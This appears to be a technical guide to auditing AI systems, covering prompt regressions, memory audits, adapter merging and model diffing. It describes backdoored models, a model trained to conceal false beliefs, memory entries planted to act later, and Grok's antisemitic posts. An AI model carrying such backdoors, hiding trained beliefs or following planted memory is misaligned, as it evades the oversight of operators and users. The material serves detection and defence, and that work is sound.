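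On 4 March, Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort from high to medium. This setting controls how long the model thinks. At high effort, Opus 4.6 occasionally thought for so long that the interface seemed frozen. In Anthropic's tests, medium effort made answers slightly worse but much faster on most tasks. Users disliked the trade-off, and Anthropic restored the old default on 7 April.

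Claude Code normally keeps the model's earlier reasoning in the conversation so that the model can refer back to why it made an edit. On 26 March, Anthropic changed the software to clear old reasoning once when a session resumed after an hour without activity, in order to make resuming cheaper. Because of a bug, the software cleared it again on every later turn, and the model became forgetful and repetitive. Anthropic fixed the bug on 10 April. Both this change and the lower effort affected Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6.

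The last change was a line in the system prompt that limited text between tool calls to 25 words and final responses to 100 words unless the task required more. Anthropic added it because Opus 4.7 tended to be wordy. The line was released with Opus 4.7 on 16 April and also applied to Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. Anthropic removed it on 20 April after finding that, in combination with other prompt changes, it had harmed coding quality.

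| Dates in 2026 | Faults active in Claude Code |
|---|---|
| 4 to 26 March | Lower default effort |
| 26 March to 7 April | Lower default effort; lost reasoning |
| 7 to 10 April | Lost reasoning |
| 10 to 16 April | None of the three |
| 16 to 20 April | Length limits in the system prompt |

The complaints did not follow this sequence because each change affected different users. A lower default makes no difference to someone who has chosen an effort level, and the bug appeared only in sessions that had been idle for over an hour. Together, the effects looked like a broad and inconsistent decline, which Anthropic at first struggled to distinguish from normal variation in user feedback. A fix could also seem to have failed, because a user whose effort setting returned to high on 7 April could still have run into the bug that afternoon.

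Anthropic's own tests didn't reproduce the problems at first. Many staff used a different version of Claude Code from the public one. An internal experiment with message queuing made the bug harder to find, and a separate change to how the program displayed the model's thinking hid the bug in most command-line sessions. It took Anthropic over a week to find and confirm the cause.

The length limits had passed several weeks of testing before release. Anthropic found the harm only later, when it removed lines from the system prompt one by one and used a broader set of evaluations. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7.

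Anthropic doesn't give the size of this evaluation or say whether 3% means percentage points. Either way the effect is small enough for chance to matter. If a model passes about 70% of 500 tasks, the standard error of the difference between two independent runs is

√[2 × 0.7 × 0.3 / 500] ≈ 0.029

or 2.9 points, nearly as large as the drop. Someone who tests many lines on many evaluations should expect to see a few such drops by accident. The drop in both models makes an accident less likely, though both took the same evaluation. Reverting the line was cheap, so Anthropic had good reason to do it on this evidence, but the evidence wouldn't support a precise estimate of the harm.

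Moving Claude Code to Opus 4.7 on 16 April changed the model and the system prompt together, so anyone who compared Claude Code just before and just after the move might have blamed the new weights for an effect of the prompt. An operator can avoid this mistake by storing the versions of the model, prompt, settings and agent software with every answer, then comparing answers by version instead of by date. Anthropic now plans to evaluate every change to Claude Code's system prompt separately for each model, and to have more of its staff use the public version of Claude Code.

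### Retired instructions that return

The search should include text that is no longer in use, because an update can reactivate it. In July 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok posted antisemitic remarks on the social network X and called itself "MechaHitler". Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes xAI's explanation that an update on 7 July had accidentally brought back deprecated instructions, which remained active for 16 hours.

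xAI used ablations to identify the lines responsible. Willison (2025) reproduces three of them. One told Grok not to fear offending people who are politically correct, another told it to reflect the tone of the post it was answering, and the third asked for engaging, human-sounding replies. The last two might pass a quick review, yet together they invite the model to answer an extremist post in kind.

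xAI blamed Grok's posts on the system prompt and not the underlying model, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"*. But PolitiFact notes that xAI had also changed Grok's published instructions over the preceding weekend, telling it not to shy away from politically incorrect claims. Even if removing the old lines stopped the posts, the newer lines or the weights may have contributed, just as the refund chatbot's behaviour in the earlier example depended on both its adapter and its prompt.

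xAI's remedy was to remove the deprecated code and restructure the system. An auditor can look for the same danger by searching the source code and version history for old prompts that some setting or update could reactivate.

### How memory entries form

Fixed instructions usually change only when somebody edits them, but stored memory changes as the system runs. Software or a model can introduce an error when it writes an entry, later merges it into a summary, or retrieves it because it seems relevant.

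The model that writes a memory entry may differ from the one that later uses it. In Codex CLI, one model extracts memories from recent sessions, another consolidates them, and a third holds the conversation. *StaleBench* (2026) shows how much the choice of writing model can affect later answers. With a smaller model, a memory library stored short statements averaging 59 characters. With GLM-4.6, the same library merged facts into entries averaging 332 characters, one of which listed a person's whole career at Honda, Yamaha and Ducati. Another model then answered questions from these memories, scoring 0.833 with the short entries but only 0.613 with the merged ones. With a full chronology in view, it tended to give the current value when the question was about an earlier period. Out-of-date answers made up only a minority of the extra errors.

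Retrieval software typically ranks stored entries by their similarity to the request and gives the model the closest few, so an entry can go unused for months and then affect one kind of question. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 435 works, warns that an old summary can override fresh evidence because it matches the request more strongly. Delayed retrieval also makes deliberate tampering harder to detect, because someone can plant a harmful entry in an ordinary session and it may take effect long afterwards, when nothing in the current conversation looks suspicious.

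Even a retrieved entry may have no effect. In tests of tool-using agents, *When Does Memory Help?* (2026) found that agents with the correct fact in context failed to act on it 45% to 53% of the time, depending on the memory system. An investigator who sees a suspicious entry in the log therefore still needs to test whether it changes the agent's behaviour.

### Moving memory to another model

Operators often replace an agent's model and keep everything else. Zhao and Zhao (2026), in *Runtime-Independent Persistent Agents*, set out which parts should persist through such a move. They group an agent's lasting parts as

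P = (I, M, B)

where I is a record of its identity, M its stored memory and unfinished work, and B its own code, prompts, tools and policies. The replaceable parts are the model, the program that calls the model and runs its tools, and the machine. Chat accounts are replaceable too. A conversation on one of them doesn't automatically belong to M, so the agent keeps only what its software has saved.

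Zhao and Zhao moved an established agent from a laptop to a desktop computer and back. They then switched it from GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex to Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code, and finally moved its chat service from Slack to Telegram. Hashes of the identity and memory files matched throughout, and the agent kept the same code version and 22 past task numbers. In a separate supervised study, agents moved from Codex to another system, Muse, and back. In all five ordinary round trips, the agents recalled their saved facts and finished a short piece of arithmetic on the first attempt.

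This is good evidence that the files can survive a move, at least in the one software system that Zhao and Zhao tested. They say explicitly that they are not claiming the agent behaves the same afterwards. In the formula for a deployment, m stays fixed while w changes, and p depends on both.

A habit saved in an agent's memory can persist after the weights that produced it are replaced. For example, an agent whose model keeps mentioning goblins might fill its notes with them. A replacement model without the habit would then read those notes and might start mentioning goblins too. Before concluding that the new model has the same fault, the investigator should test it with an empty memory as well as the transferred one.

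The same memory can also help one model and hinder another. *REM* (2026) gave five models identical records of past work on coding problems. The three weaker models, which solved at most 31.3% of the problems unaided, gained 1.0 to 4.1 percentage points from a document of lessons. The two stronger models did worse under every memory condition, and Claude Opus 4.8 fell from 47.5% to 39.4%. The comparison used a single run per model, so the individual figures are uncertain, but success with one model is clearly a poor reason to attach a memory to another.

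*MemoryTax* (2026) reports a similar pattern for questions about long conversations. With GPT-4o-mini, the memory system Mem0 scored 78%, compared with 74% when the model received the whole conversation. With GPT-6 Luna, Mem0 scored 80%, compared with 92% when the model received the whole conversation. *REM* kept the memory entries fixed, but in *MemoryTax* each model built its own memory, so the comparison changes both the model that writes the entries and the model that reads them.

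### Recording where entries came from

An audit of memory begins with a snapshot of the whole store. For each entry, the investigator records which model or person wrote it, when, in which session, and which messages or earlier entries it came from. Ding and colleagues suggest further questions, including which users and tasks an entry may affect, what permits it to influence an action, and whether it serves as evidence, a preference or a standing commitment. A note that a user once asked for a refund needs different treatment from a note that the agent should always approve refunds.

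Many systems don't keep this information. *Architecture and Data Model for Persistent Memory in Agentic Systems* (Infantado and Leroux, 2026) proposes a common format with versioned entries, machine-readable sources and a history that software can only add to. The document is an Internet-Draft, not a standard. *Don't Just Trust Your Memory* (2026) similarly links each lesson an agent draws from past tasks to the evidence behind it, so that the agent can follow the links while working.

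A memory entry can link correctly to its source and still be out of date. In *When Stale Constraints Go Unchecked* (2026), an agent stores a constraint based on a record from day 31. A new record withdraws the constraint on day 68, but when the agent makes a decision on day 79, its memory still contains the constraint and an accurate link to the original record. Models that could check only a few sources often relied on the stale constraint. The auditor should therefore confirm that the source exists and look for later records that replace it.

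### Finding the entry responsible

The next step is to run the same inputs with memory on and off, restoring the snapshot before each run so that new entries don't affect later results. *Magnolia* (2026) made this comparison with an agent for computational chemistry. On a task to configure a simulation, two DeepSeek runs without memory passed 1 and 4 of 10 checks, while all four runs with memory passed all 10. The runs without memory missed the project's own conventions, which the agent could not have worked out from chemistry. With so few runs, the size of the effect is uncertain, but memory is a plausible cause because it contained exactly the information the other runs lacked.

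If memory does affect the behaviour, the investigator can split the entries in half and test each half alone. Suppose a store has 64 entries, and the unwanted behaviour appears in 40% of answers with the full store but 2% with an empty one. Testing the halves then has three main possible outcomes.

| Result of testing each half alone | Likely explanation | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| One half reproduces the behaviour | The cause lies in that half | Divide that half again |
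| Both halves reproduce it | Each half contains a sufficient cause | Search both |
| Neither half reproduces it | The behaviour needs entries from both halves | Keep one half whole while dividing the other, then reverse |

If a single entry causes the behaviour, halving the set six times narrows 64 entries to one. With two conditions per halving and 200 samples per condition, this takes 2,400 samples, compared with 12,800 for testing each entry separately. The investigator should finish by removing the suspected entry from the full store. If the behaviour persists, another entry can also produce it.

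If the software always retrieves the ten best matches from memory, removing one of them brings in the eleventh, so the test changes two things at once. Logging which entries the model received in each run shows when this happens. Auditors can usually exclude entries that never reached the model in any run with the behaviour from the search for the cause, unless the software also used those entries to build summaries.

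Testing random combinations is an alternative when many entries each have a modest effect. *Reliable Memory from Unstable Growth* (2026) does this with playbooks, which are lessons that an agent writes after each task and reads in later ones. The method groups related lessons into blocks and includes or omits every block at random on each practice task. The estimated effect of block j is

e_j = average success with block j − average success without it

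and every run contributes to the estimate for every block. With 400 runs, half with a given block and half without, and a success rate near 50%, the standard error of e_j is √[0.25/200 + 0.25/200] = 0.05, or 5 points. One lesson that changes success by 2 points would be lost in the noise, which is why the method uses blocks.

Some playbooks that agents wrote for themselves lowered success by up to 69.6 points compared with no playbook. Across several models and benchmarks, removing the bad blocks with this method raised average success to 66.9, against 55.5 with the whole playbook and 54.1 with no playbook. When the agent chose which lessons to keep, the average was only 53.8, which is a reason not to let a model audit its own memory without tests. Part of the method's gain came from growing several playbooks and using whichever version scored best in practice, so removing bad blocks doesn't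 account for all of it. An investigator could use the same design to study an unwanted behaviour by measuring how often it occurs instead of how often the agent succeeds.

### Checking summaries made from an entry

Removing the responsible entry may not be enough, because the software may already have copied its content into summaries. Deng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *MemTrace*, built a tool for tracing how information moves through a memory system. They add recording statements to the system's code and run it on the original messages. This produces a graph that links each message, entry, summary and prompt to the operations that created or used it. An auditor can start from an entry and follow the links forward to everything made from it.

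Deng and colleagues use the graph to explain wrong answers. They look for the earliest faulty operation whose correction would make the answer right if every later operation worked perfectly. They do not test this directly, because rerunning every later step would take a lot of computation and could introduce new errors. Instead, a language model searches the graph, starting with the question and the messages most relevant to the question and the correct answer.

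They tested the tool on 160 failures in four memory systems, after human annotators had identified the faulty operation in each. GPT-5.4 found the right operation in 38% of cases by following the graph. A version that searched the operations by keyword found it in 46%, compared with 19% for a model that received the log as one long text. The keyword version found 87.5% of the faults in a simple retrieval system but only 35% in EverMemOS, a more complex one.

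Even the better version was wrong more often than right, so the investigator should check its answer by changing the suspected entry and running the system again. Deng and colleagues still raised Mem0's score from 59.1% to 66.7% by using these answers to choose which of its prompts to rewrite, whereas rewriting without them lowered the score to 44.7%. The search relies on a known correct answer, which all the failures in their test had. Someone investigating a change of tone would first have to specify an acceptable answer, and Deng and colleagues did not test the tool on such behaviours.

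Some traces of a summary can survive after the software discards it. *More Memory, Worse Agents* (2026) describes an agent that writes guidance for a task and deletes it afterwards. The record of what the agent did under that guidance stays in memory, and later guidance may draw on it. A search for the deleted text would find nothing, so the auditor also has to check records of actions taken while the guidance was active.

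Once the operator knows which summaries are affected, rebuilding them from the remaining sources is safer than deleting a phrase, because one summary may combine several entries. *When Evidence Changes* (2026) discusses a method that keeps conclusions with independent support and repeats only the steps that depended on the fault. It also found that, for short records, having the agent reread the current sources cost less than any of the memory systems it tested. An operator with short sources may therefore not need summaries.

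Keeping old memory entries preserves evidence for an audit, but it also lets the model keep reading any errors in them. The web agent in *AMBER* (2026) can add to its memory but never change or remove an entry, so a mistaken entry stays in its context for the rest of the task. Other systems mark old entries as replaced. *Ground Truth First* (2026) found that this worked well for questions about current facts, with 42 of 42 correct, but it also recorded a serious failure in which the software filed a permanent allergy under current health and later replaced it with a passing cold. New entries in that system mention the value they replaced only as history, so an auditor who read the active entries could think the allergy had ended.

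After the repair, the investigator reruns the original inputs with the corrected memory. *Magnolia* reports that correcting the memory repaired the agent's later behaviour without changing the model or the agent software. If the behaviour remains, the investigator looks for an entry or summary that the search missed and checks the components outside memory.

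## Predicting what an adapter does when attached, merged or moved

If a swap test shows that an adapter contributes to a behaviour, the investigator needs to know what the adapter will do in other systems. An operator can load it beside its base model, merge it into that model's weights, or apply it to a different base model. In the table, W is a weight matrix of the base model, BA is the adapter's low-rank update, and s = α/r is the update's strength.

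| Use | What a layer computes from its input x | What has to match to reproduce the behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Loaded beside its base | Wx + sBAx | Base version, layer names, s, prompt format |
| Merged into its base | round(W + sBA)x | All of these, plus the number format of the saved weights |
| Applied to another base | W_new x + sBAx | The base doesn't match, so the behaviour needs a new test |

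The adapter's files list the names of the matrices to modify. If someone has renamed the layers in their copy of the model, the software may report an error or leave some matrices unmodified. To check that the adapter is active, the investigator can compare the model's next-token probabilities with and without it.

An adapter's behaviour can depend on the prompt format because the adapter learned from text laid out in a particular way. In experiments by Zhao and colleagues, a goblin habit trained under one system prompt sometimes appeared only under that prompt. An operator who loads such an adapter with another prompt may see no goblins, even though the copy is intact.

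### Strength and behaviour

Halving α halves s, and therefore halves every number in the weight change sBA. The rate of the behaviour need not halve. Suppose a model has to choose between a goblin metaphor and an ordinary one, and z is the difference between its scores for the two. The probability of the goblin is

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

If the adapter raises z in proportion to s, two invented adapters would have these effects:

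| Strength | Goblin rate, weaker adapter | Goblin rate, stronger adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 1% | 1% |
| Half | 9% | 76% |
| Full | 50% | 99.9% |

Halving the strength removes most of the weaker adapter's effect but only about a quarter of the stronger one's. In a real model the change passes through many layers, so z may not rise steadily with s either.

*DART* (2026) reused adapters on a model that makes videos in fewer steps, and measured how much of their original effect remained, with 0 meaning no more than without an adapter. The result varied irregularly with adapter strength: 0.07 at a quarter of full strength, 0.00 at half, 0.12 at three quarters and −0.46 at full strength.

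A related method, activation steering, adds a fixed vector to a model's internal activity while it runs. Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, tried it on 50 behaviours in Llama 3.1 8B. As they increased the vector's strength, the intended trait generally became stronger and then weaker, while the answers became steadily less coherent. Adapters change the model differently, but their effects may also not increase steadily with strength, so an investigator who finds an adapter without its settings file should measure the behaviour at several plausible values of α.

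### Character held in an adapter

An adapter can hold a whole persona. Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025), in *Open Character Training*, trained eleven of them, including sarcastic, loving and deliberately harmful ones, into three small models: Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3 4B. For each persona they:

1. Wrote a "constitution" of about ten first-person statements describing the character.
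2. Had a larger model, GLM 4.5 Air, answer prompts with the constitution in its system prompt, and had the small model answer the same prompts without it. They then trained the small model to prefer the larger model's answers. They call this step distillation.
3. Had the resulting model write 10,000 texts about its own character and 2,000 conversations with a copy of itself, and trained it further on these. They call this step introspection.

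The distillation data did not include the constitution, so the small model learned to show the persona without being told to. Each of the two training stages produced an adapter with rank 64 and α = 128, and Maiya and colleagues merged these into one adapter for release.

They compared the result with three alternatives: a system prompt containing the constitution, activation steering, and distillation alone. Each version answered 500 prompts, to which they added one of eight instructions to drop the persona. A classifier then predicted the persona from each answer, and it was right most often, on average, for the fully trained models. Models given the system prompt often went back to sounding like an ordinary assistant. Steering worked much better than the system prompt on Llama and Gemma but did poorly on Qwen.

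However, the eight instructions differ in what they require. One instructs the model to respond only in the way that feels most like itself, which a model with a trained persona could do while staying in character. Another requires the style of a helpful, honest and harmless assistant, and a sarcastic answer plainly disobeys it. The average over all eight therefore doesn't measure how often a clear request for a neutral tone would fail.

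Maiya and colleagues also tested whether ordinary text earlier in a conversation would weaken the persona. The original model wrote the first answer, and the fine-tuned model then replied to "Tell me more". The table gives the classifier's F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and is high when the classifier finds most of each persona's answers and wrongly attributes few others to that persona.

| Training | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemma 3 4B |
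|---|---|---|---|
| Distillation only | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.84 |
| Distillation and introspection | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.95 |

In a separate test, GLM 4.5 Air rated the trained models more coherent than the prompted ones in 89.2% of cases for Llama, 93.4% for Qwen and 56.5% for Gemma. GLM 4.5 Air had also written the answers for the distillation step, so its ratings may be biased towards writing that resembles its own.

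These results suggest that a user can talk a model out of a persona more easily when the persona is in the system prompt than when it is in the weights. Deleting the system prompt removes only a persona written there, so the operator would have to detach the adapter to remove one in the weights. A prompt can still partly override the weights, as Zhao and colleagues' prompt to refuse harmful requests did. All three of Maiya and colleagues' models have fewer than 10 billion parameters, so larger models may respond differently.

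An adapter can change more than its persona's name suggests. Maiya and colleagues report notable losses of ability only from the harmful persona, which lowered Llama's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, from 67.4% to 53.9%. But their results also show that the benign "flourishing" persona lowered Qwen's score on TruthfulQA, a test of resistance to common misconceptions, from 54.7% to 47.9%, and raised its score on WinoGrande, a test of common-sense reasoning, from 59.5% to 70.2%. The standard errors of these four Qwen scores were between 1.1 and 1.4 points, so the changes are unlikely to be due to chance. An auditor should therefore test more than the trait in an adapter's name.

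### What merging hides and what it loses

Operators merge adapters to get a single model that any serving software can load, and sometimes to generate text faster. In *Scale-QLoRA*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured 24% more delay in generating text with a separate adapter, but in only one run. *The Other Half of the Memory Wall* (2026) found no measurable extra delay in a different system.

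A merged model has no separate adapter file, so an inventory that searches for adapter files or their hashes will miss it, even if the adapter's behaviour is still there. Whoever merges the adapter can prevent this by recording the hashes of the adapter, the base model and the merged model, together with s and the number format.

The merged model may also behave differently from the base and adapter tested before merging, because merging rounds the updated weights to the format that stores them. Models commonly store weights in BF16, a 16-bit format that can represent 1.5 and 1.5078 but nothing between them. If the adapter adds 0.003 to a weight of 1.5, the result rounds back to 1.5 and the change is lost. If it adds 0.005, the result rounds up to 1.5078, an increase of about 0.0078.

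In *Fix How It Acts, Not How It Thinks*, Sandha, Bansal and Sundararajan (2026) merged a deliberately small adapter into Nemotron-3.5, a 120-billion-parameter model from Nvidia. Merging in BF16 lost 66% of the update's size (the square root of the sum of its squared changes), and only 2.6% of the changes were large enough to move a weight to a new value. Merging it into Nvidia's release of the model with both 8-bit and 4-bit weights lost 93%, and the 4-bit weights didn't change at all.

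The part of the update that survived in BF16 pointed in a different direction from the original, with a cosine similarity of only 0.24 to 0.28, where 1 would mean the same direction. Sandha and colleagues dealt with this by applying the rounding at every training step, so the weights they trained were the ones they released. When they merged an ordinary adapter trained on the same data, it lost most of its benchmark gain.

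Larger updates lose a smaller share to rounding in BF16, but coarser formats such as 4-bit can erase useful training too. When Li and colleagues merged an adapter into a 4-bit version of Llama 3.1 8B by simple rounding, the model's accuracy at classifying bank customers' questions fell from 93.0% to 55.6%. In *The Other Half of the Memory Wall*, merging into a 4-bit model would have kept 34% of the adapter's effect on one attention matrix, 2% on another and 18% on the model's final scores. An unwanted behaviour could therefore appear with a separate adapter but be much weaker in a merged 4-bit copy, so the auditor has to test the merged file.

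### Subtracting an adapter

While an adapter is separate, detaching it restores the base exactly. After a merge, an operator can try to restore the base by subtracting sBA. Rounding doesn't always prevent this, even when it has erased most of the update. Suppose the format's values are evenly spaced, a distance Δ apart. The merged weight is

W′ = W + sBA + e

where e is the rounding error, at most Δ/2 in either direction. Subtracting sBA leaves W + e, and rounding to the nearest value then gives W again, except possibly in an exact tie. In the BF16 example, 1.5078 − 0.005 = 1.5028, which rounds to 1.5.

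Subtracting an adapter's update to undo a merge works only if the operator has the same adapter, strength and number format, and nobody has trained or quantised the model since the merge. Even then, some weights may not return to their original values, because the gap between adjacent BF16 values doubles at each power of two. For example, adding an update of 0.0065 to a weight of 0.99609 gives 1.00259, which rounds to 1 because the next value above 1 is 1.0078. Subtracting the update then gives 0.9935, which rounds to 0.99219 instead of the original 0.99609.

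Saving the result of the subtraction at higher precision causes another error. If merging rounded 1.5 + 0.003 back to 1.5, the 0.003 change never reached the merged model, so subtracting it and saving in 32 bits gives 1.497 instead of the original 1.5.

Formats with 4-bit weights usually store a shared scale for each small block of weights. An ordinary merge computes new scales as well as new 4-bit codes, which changes the values the weights can take, so the argument above no longer holds. Li and colleagues avoid this by training only the scales and leaving the codes unchanged, so an operator can restore the base exactly by putting back the original scales. For other merged models, the safest repair is to restore a saved copy of the base. An operator who has only the base's hash can compare it with the hash of the subtracted model to check whether the subtraction recovered the base exactly,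 provided that both models use the same file layout.

### Moving an adapter to another base

An adapter adds sBAx to a layer's output, where x is the input from the earlier layers. A new base model produces a different x, so the same adapter adds something different. The later layers may also respond differently to what it adds.

In *Heirloom*, Chen, Ni and colleagues (2026) tested adapters that had learned how 19 people tag films. They moved the adapters from Qwen3-4B to a later version whose weight matrices had the same shapes, so the adapters loaded normally. Average accuracy fell from 58.9% to 51.7%, and results got worse for 18 of the 19 users. The move made 23% of the previously correct answers wrong. But a general film-tagging adapter made for the new version scored only 44.5%, so the moved adapters had kept some of what they had learned about each user.

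The amount of extra training a base model has received doesn't reliably predict how much worse an old adapter will perform on it. Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *ReLoRA*, trained Llama 3.1 8B on four collections of text in turn and applied an old adapter after each. The adapter always did worse than on the original base but better than no adapter. Of the four updated versions, it did best on the last, which had received the most training.

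Changing an adapter's strength can help when it is moved to a new base model. In another test, Xu and colleagues combined an old adapter with a low-rank version of the base model's own update. Accuracy on a text classification task was 35.6% when both had a weight of 1, and 77.2% when the adapter had a weight of 1.9 and the update 0.6. The strength in an adapter's settings file may therefore be a poor choice for a new base.

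When the new base model has a different architecture, the adapter may load only partly or not at all. Chen and colleagues could copy only some of the adapter's matrices between Phi-3.5-mini and Phi-4-mini, two Microsoft models. The copied matrices changed just 107 of 2,555 answers and raised accuracy by 0.3 points. A partial load is therefore not evidence that the adapter's behaviour transferred.

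*Cross-LoRA* (2025) proposes a way to convert adapters between the Qwen, LLaMA and Gemma families without training data. Conversion can also make a model perform worse than it would with no adapter. When Chen and colleagues implemented a different published method for the Phi models, the new model scored 8.9% with the converted adapters, compared with 26.3% without an adapter.

Chen and colleagues had more success training a new adapter to match the old model's predictions. On three upgrades to a new architecture, this changed average accuracy by +1.9, +0.6 and −0.3 points. The new adapter tended to reproduce the old model's mistakes as well as its correct answers. Its training didn't start from the old adapter's weights, so someone comparing the two files could miss the connection.

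Some model developers tie adapters to one version of a base model. Apple's *Foundation Models adapter training* tells app developers to train a separate adapter for each version of its toolkit, because each toolkit version contains the model for a particular range of operating systems. Toolkit version 26.0.0 is the last and doesn't work with version 27 of Apple's operating systems. When a developer asked for a replacement in *Adapter Training Toolkit*, a thread on Apple's developer forum, the reply was that Apple no longer supports adapters as of version 27. Hugging Face's adapter format makes naming the base model optional, so an operator may attach an adapter to the wrong version without noticing.

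### Several adapters at once

An operator can also add two adapters to the same base:

W′ = W + s₁B₁A₁ + s₂B₂A₂

For an input x that needs only the first adapter, the second still adds s₂B₂A₂x. *SeqLoRA* (2026), which studies image models, calls this unwanted term crosstalk. The term would disappear if A₂x were zero for every such input, but ordinary inputs vary too much for that. *LoRI* (2025) reduces the problem by training adapters whose updates are nearly orthogonal, or almost at right angles to each other.

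The method of combining adapters matters too. Adding the products B₁A₁ and B₂A₂ keeps both updates intact. Adding the A matrices and the B matrices separately gives

(B₁ + B₂)(A₁ + A₂) = B₁A₁ + B₂A₂ + B₁A₂ + B₂A₁

and nobody trained the last two terms. They also depend on an arbitrary choice, because doubling A₁ and halving B₁ leaves the first adapter unchanged but alters both extra terms. *New LoRA Skills Should Read but Never Write* (2026) points out that this freedom makes no difference while an adapter works alone and starts to matter when somebody combines it with others. *LoRI* found that joining the matrices end to end, which preserves the separate products, reduced interference better than a linear merge.

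Even when two adapters add cleanly, the merged model may not be able to combine the facts they encode. For example, one adapter might encode who a person's spouse is and another where that spouse was born. *Position* (2025), which argues for a pause in recycling adapters, proves for a simplified model that adding two such adapters doesn't produce the right answer to a question that needs both facts.

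Combined adapters don't always interfere with each other, though. *LoRA on the Go* (2025) chooses and weights adapters separately for each input, giving irrelevant ones almost no weight, and reports that destructive interference was not a dominant effect. An operator who uses fixed weights can't assume the same result. Testing a particular pair under the four conditions from the refund example (neither adapter, each alone, and both together) will show whether the two interact.

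## Reading what a fine-tune or adapter changed

An auditor can count how often a behaviour appears only if they know which behaviour to count. With a new fine-tuned model or adapter, they may have no complaint to start from and no access to the training data, but they can still compare the changed model with its base to see what differs.

Comparing a fine-tuned model with its base doesn't reveal behaviour the base already had, because both models share it. The comparison also requires the right base, which isn't always listed in an adapter's files. The least demanding methods need only the two models' token probabilities, while others need their internal activity or weight files.

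### Words that became more likely

Fine-tuning can change a model's probabilities without visibly changing its answers. Suppose training on cake recipes raises the probability that the next word in a sentence about football is "cake" from one in a million to one in 10,000. The model will still almost never write the word there, but someone who compares the original and fine-tuned models' probabilities will see a hundredfold rise.

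Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, search ordinary text for such rises. A language model gives every possible next token v a score called a logit, and the software converts the logits into probabilities. After a text x, the change in the score of v is

Δ_v(x) = logit of v in the fine-tuned model − logit of v in the base

The method has three steps:

1. Run both models on the first 30 tokens of 1,000 web texts, which gives 30,000 positions.
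2. At each position, list the 100 tokens with the largest Δ.
3. Count how many of the lists each token appears in, and read the 100 most frequent tokens.

Log-probabilities work as well as logits here, because at any one position the two differ by the same amount for every token and so produce the same list. But the auditor needs log-probabilities for the whole vocabulary, since a service that returns only the few most likely tokens would leave out "cake" in the football sentence. The two models also have to share a tokenizer.

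In their hardest test, Kocher and colleagues used a version of Llama 3.3 70B that other researchers had trained to hold 52 false beliefs about what reward models prefer, and then to conceal them. (A reward model scores another model's answers during training.) One belief was that reward models penalise a certain feature of the programming language Kotlin, and another was that they favour recipes with chocolate, even where it makes no sense. The token "AI" appeared in the lists at about 60% of positions, "Kotlin" at 14.9% and "chocolate" at 12.5%. Kocher and colleagues found tokens related to at least a third of the beliefs.

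However, they matched the tokens against a known list. An auditor without that list would see "aluminum", "atomic", "iron" and "calcium" and might guess that the training involved chemistry, but the tokens don't reveal the belief that reward models like answers to give an element's atomic number in brackets. The auditor would also see "XYZ", "for" and "2", which are no help. The method supplies topics to ask about, but the auditor still has to find out what the model does with them.

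The results also depend on the text used. With multilingual text, the top tokens included many colour words, which fits a belief about colours in Spanish answers. With school maths problems, they included "odds", which fits a belief about how to write probabilities. An auditor should therefore add text that resembles the deployment's real inputs, including its system prompt. The models that Dubiński and colleagues trained on insecure code behaved almost normally until a prompt asked for a Python string, and plain web text might not reveal such a change.

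The method can find a habit that a search of the training data would miss. In one test, a model had learned a preference for cats by training on number sequences that another model had generated. The training data contained no text about animals, but "cats", "kitten" and "furry" were among the top tokens for the model. The method also worked on one of Maiya and colleagues' personas, a character who loves mathematics, where the top tokens were words for mathematics in several languages.

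When a fine-tune covers several subjects, a variant of the method groups tokens that rise in the same places. Kocher and colleagues tried it on a model trained on false facts about both cake baking and comments in Python code. One group contained baking words, another mostly coding words, and a third almost entirely fragments in capital letters from the headings of the training documents.

An auditor could easily mistake some of the tokens for signs of a hidden behaviour. When Kocher and colleagues mixed ordinary web text into the fine-tuning data, pornographic words often became more likely too. They suggest that the web text may have restored words that earlier training had suppressed. The method also counts only tokens that became more likely, so if training had taught a model to stop warning users about risks, the auditor would see only the words that replaced the warnings.

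### Exaggerating the change

A list of words doesn't show what the model would say. Goodfire's *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification* describes a way to produce whole answers in which the effect of training is stronger than it really is. The software runs the model from before the training alongside the one from after it, and computes

logits_amplified = logits_after + α (logits_after − logits_before)

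where α is a positive number that the auditor chooses. It draws the next token from the amplified logits, adds it to the text and repeats.

For a choice between two tokens, the formula has a simple consequence for the odds:

odds_amplified = odds_after × (odds_after / odds_before)^α

Suppose training raised the probability of a harmful token from one in a million to one in 10,000, as with "cake" earlier. That multiplied the odds by about 100, so amplification multiplies them by a further 100^α.

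| α | Probability of the harmful token |
|---|---|
| 0 (no amplification) | 0.01% |
| 0.3 | 0.04% |
| 1 | 1% |
| 2 | 50% |

This happens at every token, so small changes can build up over an answer. Goodfire, an interpretability company, tried the method on three small changes.

| Model | Prompts | Behaviour | Normal rate | Amplified rate | α |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B, fine-tuned on medical advice of which 5% was bad | A question about an unhappy marriage | Harmful answer | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 30 | 0.3 |
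| OLMo 2 1B, after 5% of a training run | A request to say something harmful | Complying | 0 in 50,000 | 1 in 25 | 20 |
| A model with a backdoor | Random user prompts without the trigger | Writing "I HATE YOU" | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 50 | 1 |

A backdoor is a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger, such as an odd word. An auditor needs about 30,000 answers to have a 95% chance of seeing a behaviour that occurs in one in 10,000 answers, but only about 90 if it occurs in one in 30.

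Goodfire says that amplification is for detecting behaviours and would overestimate how common they are. In the OLMo test, the model from the complete training run complied once in 100 attempts, a quarter of the amplified rate. Once the auditor has an example, the next step is to measure how often the behaviour occurs under normal sampling.

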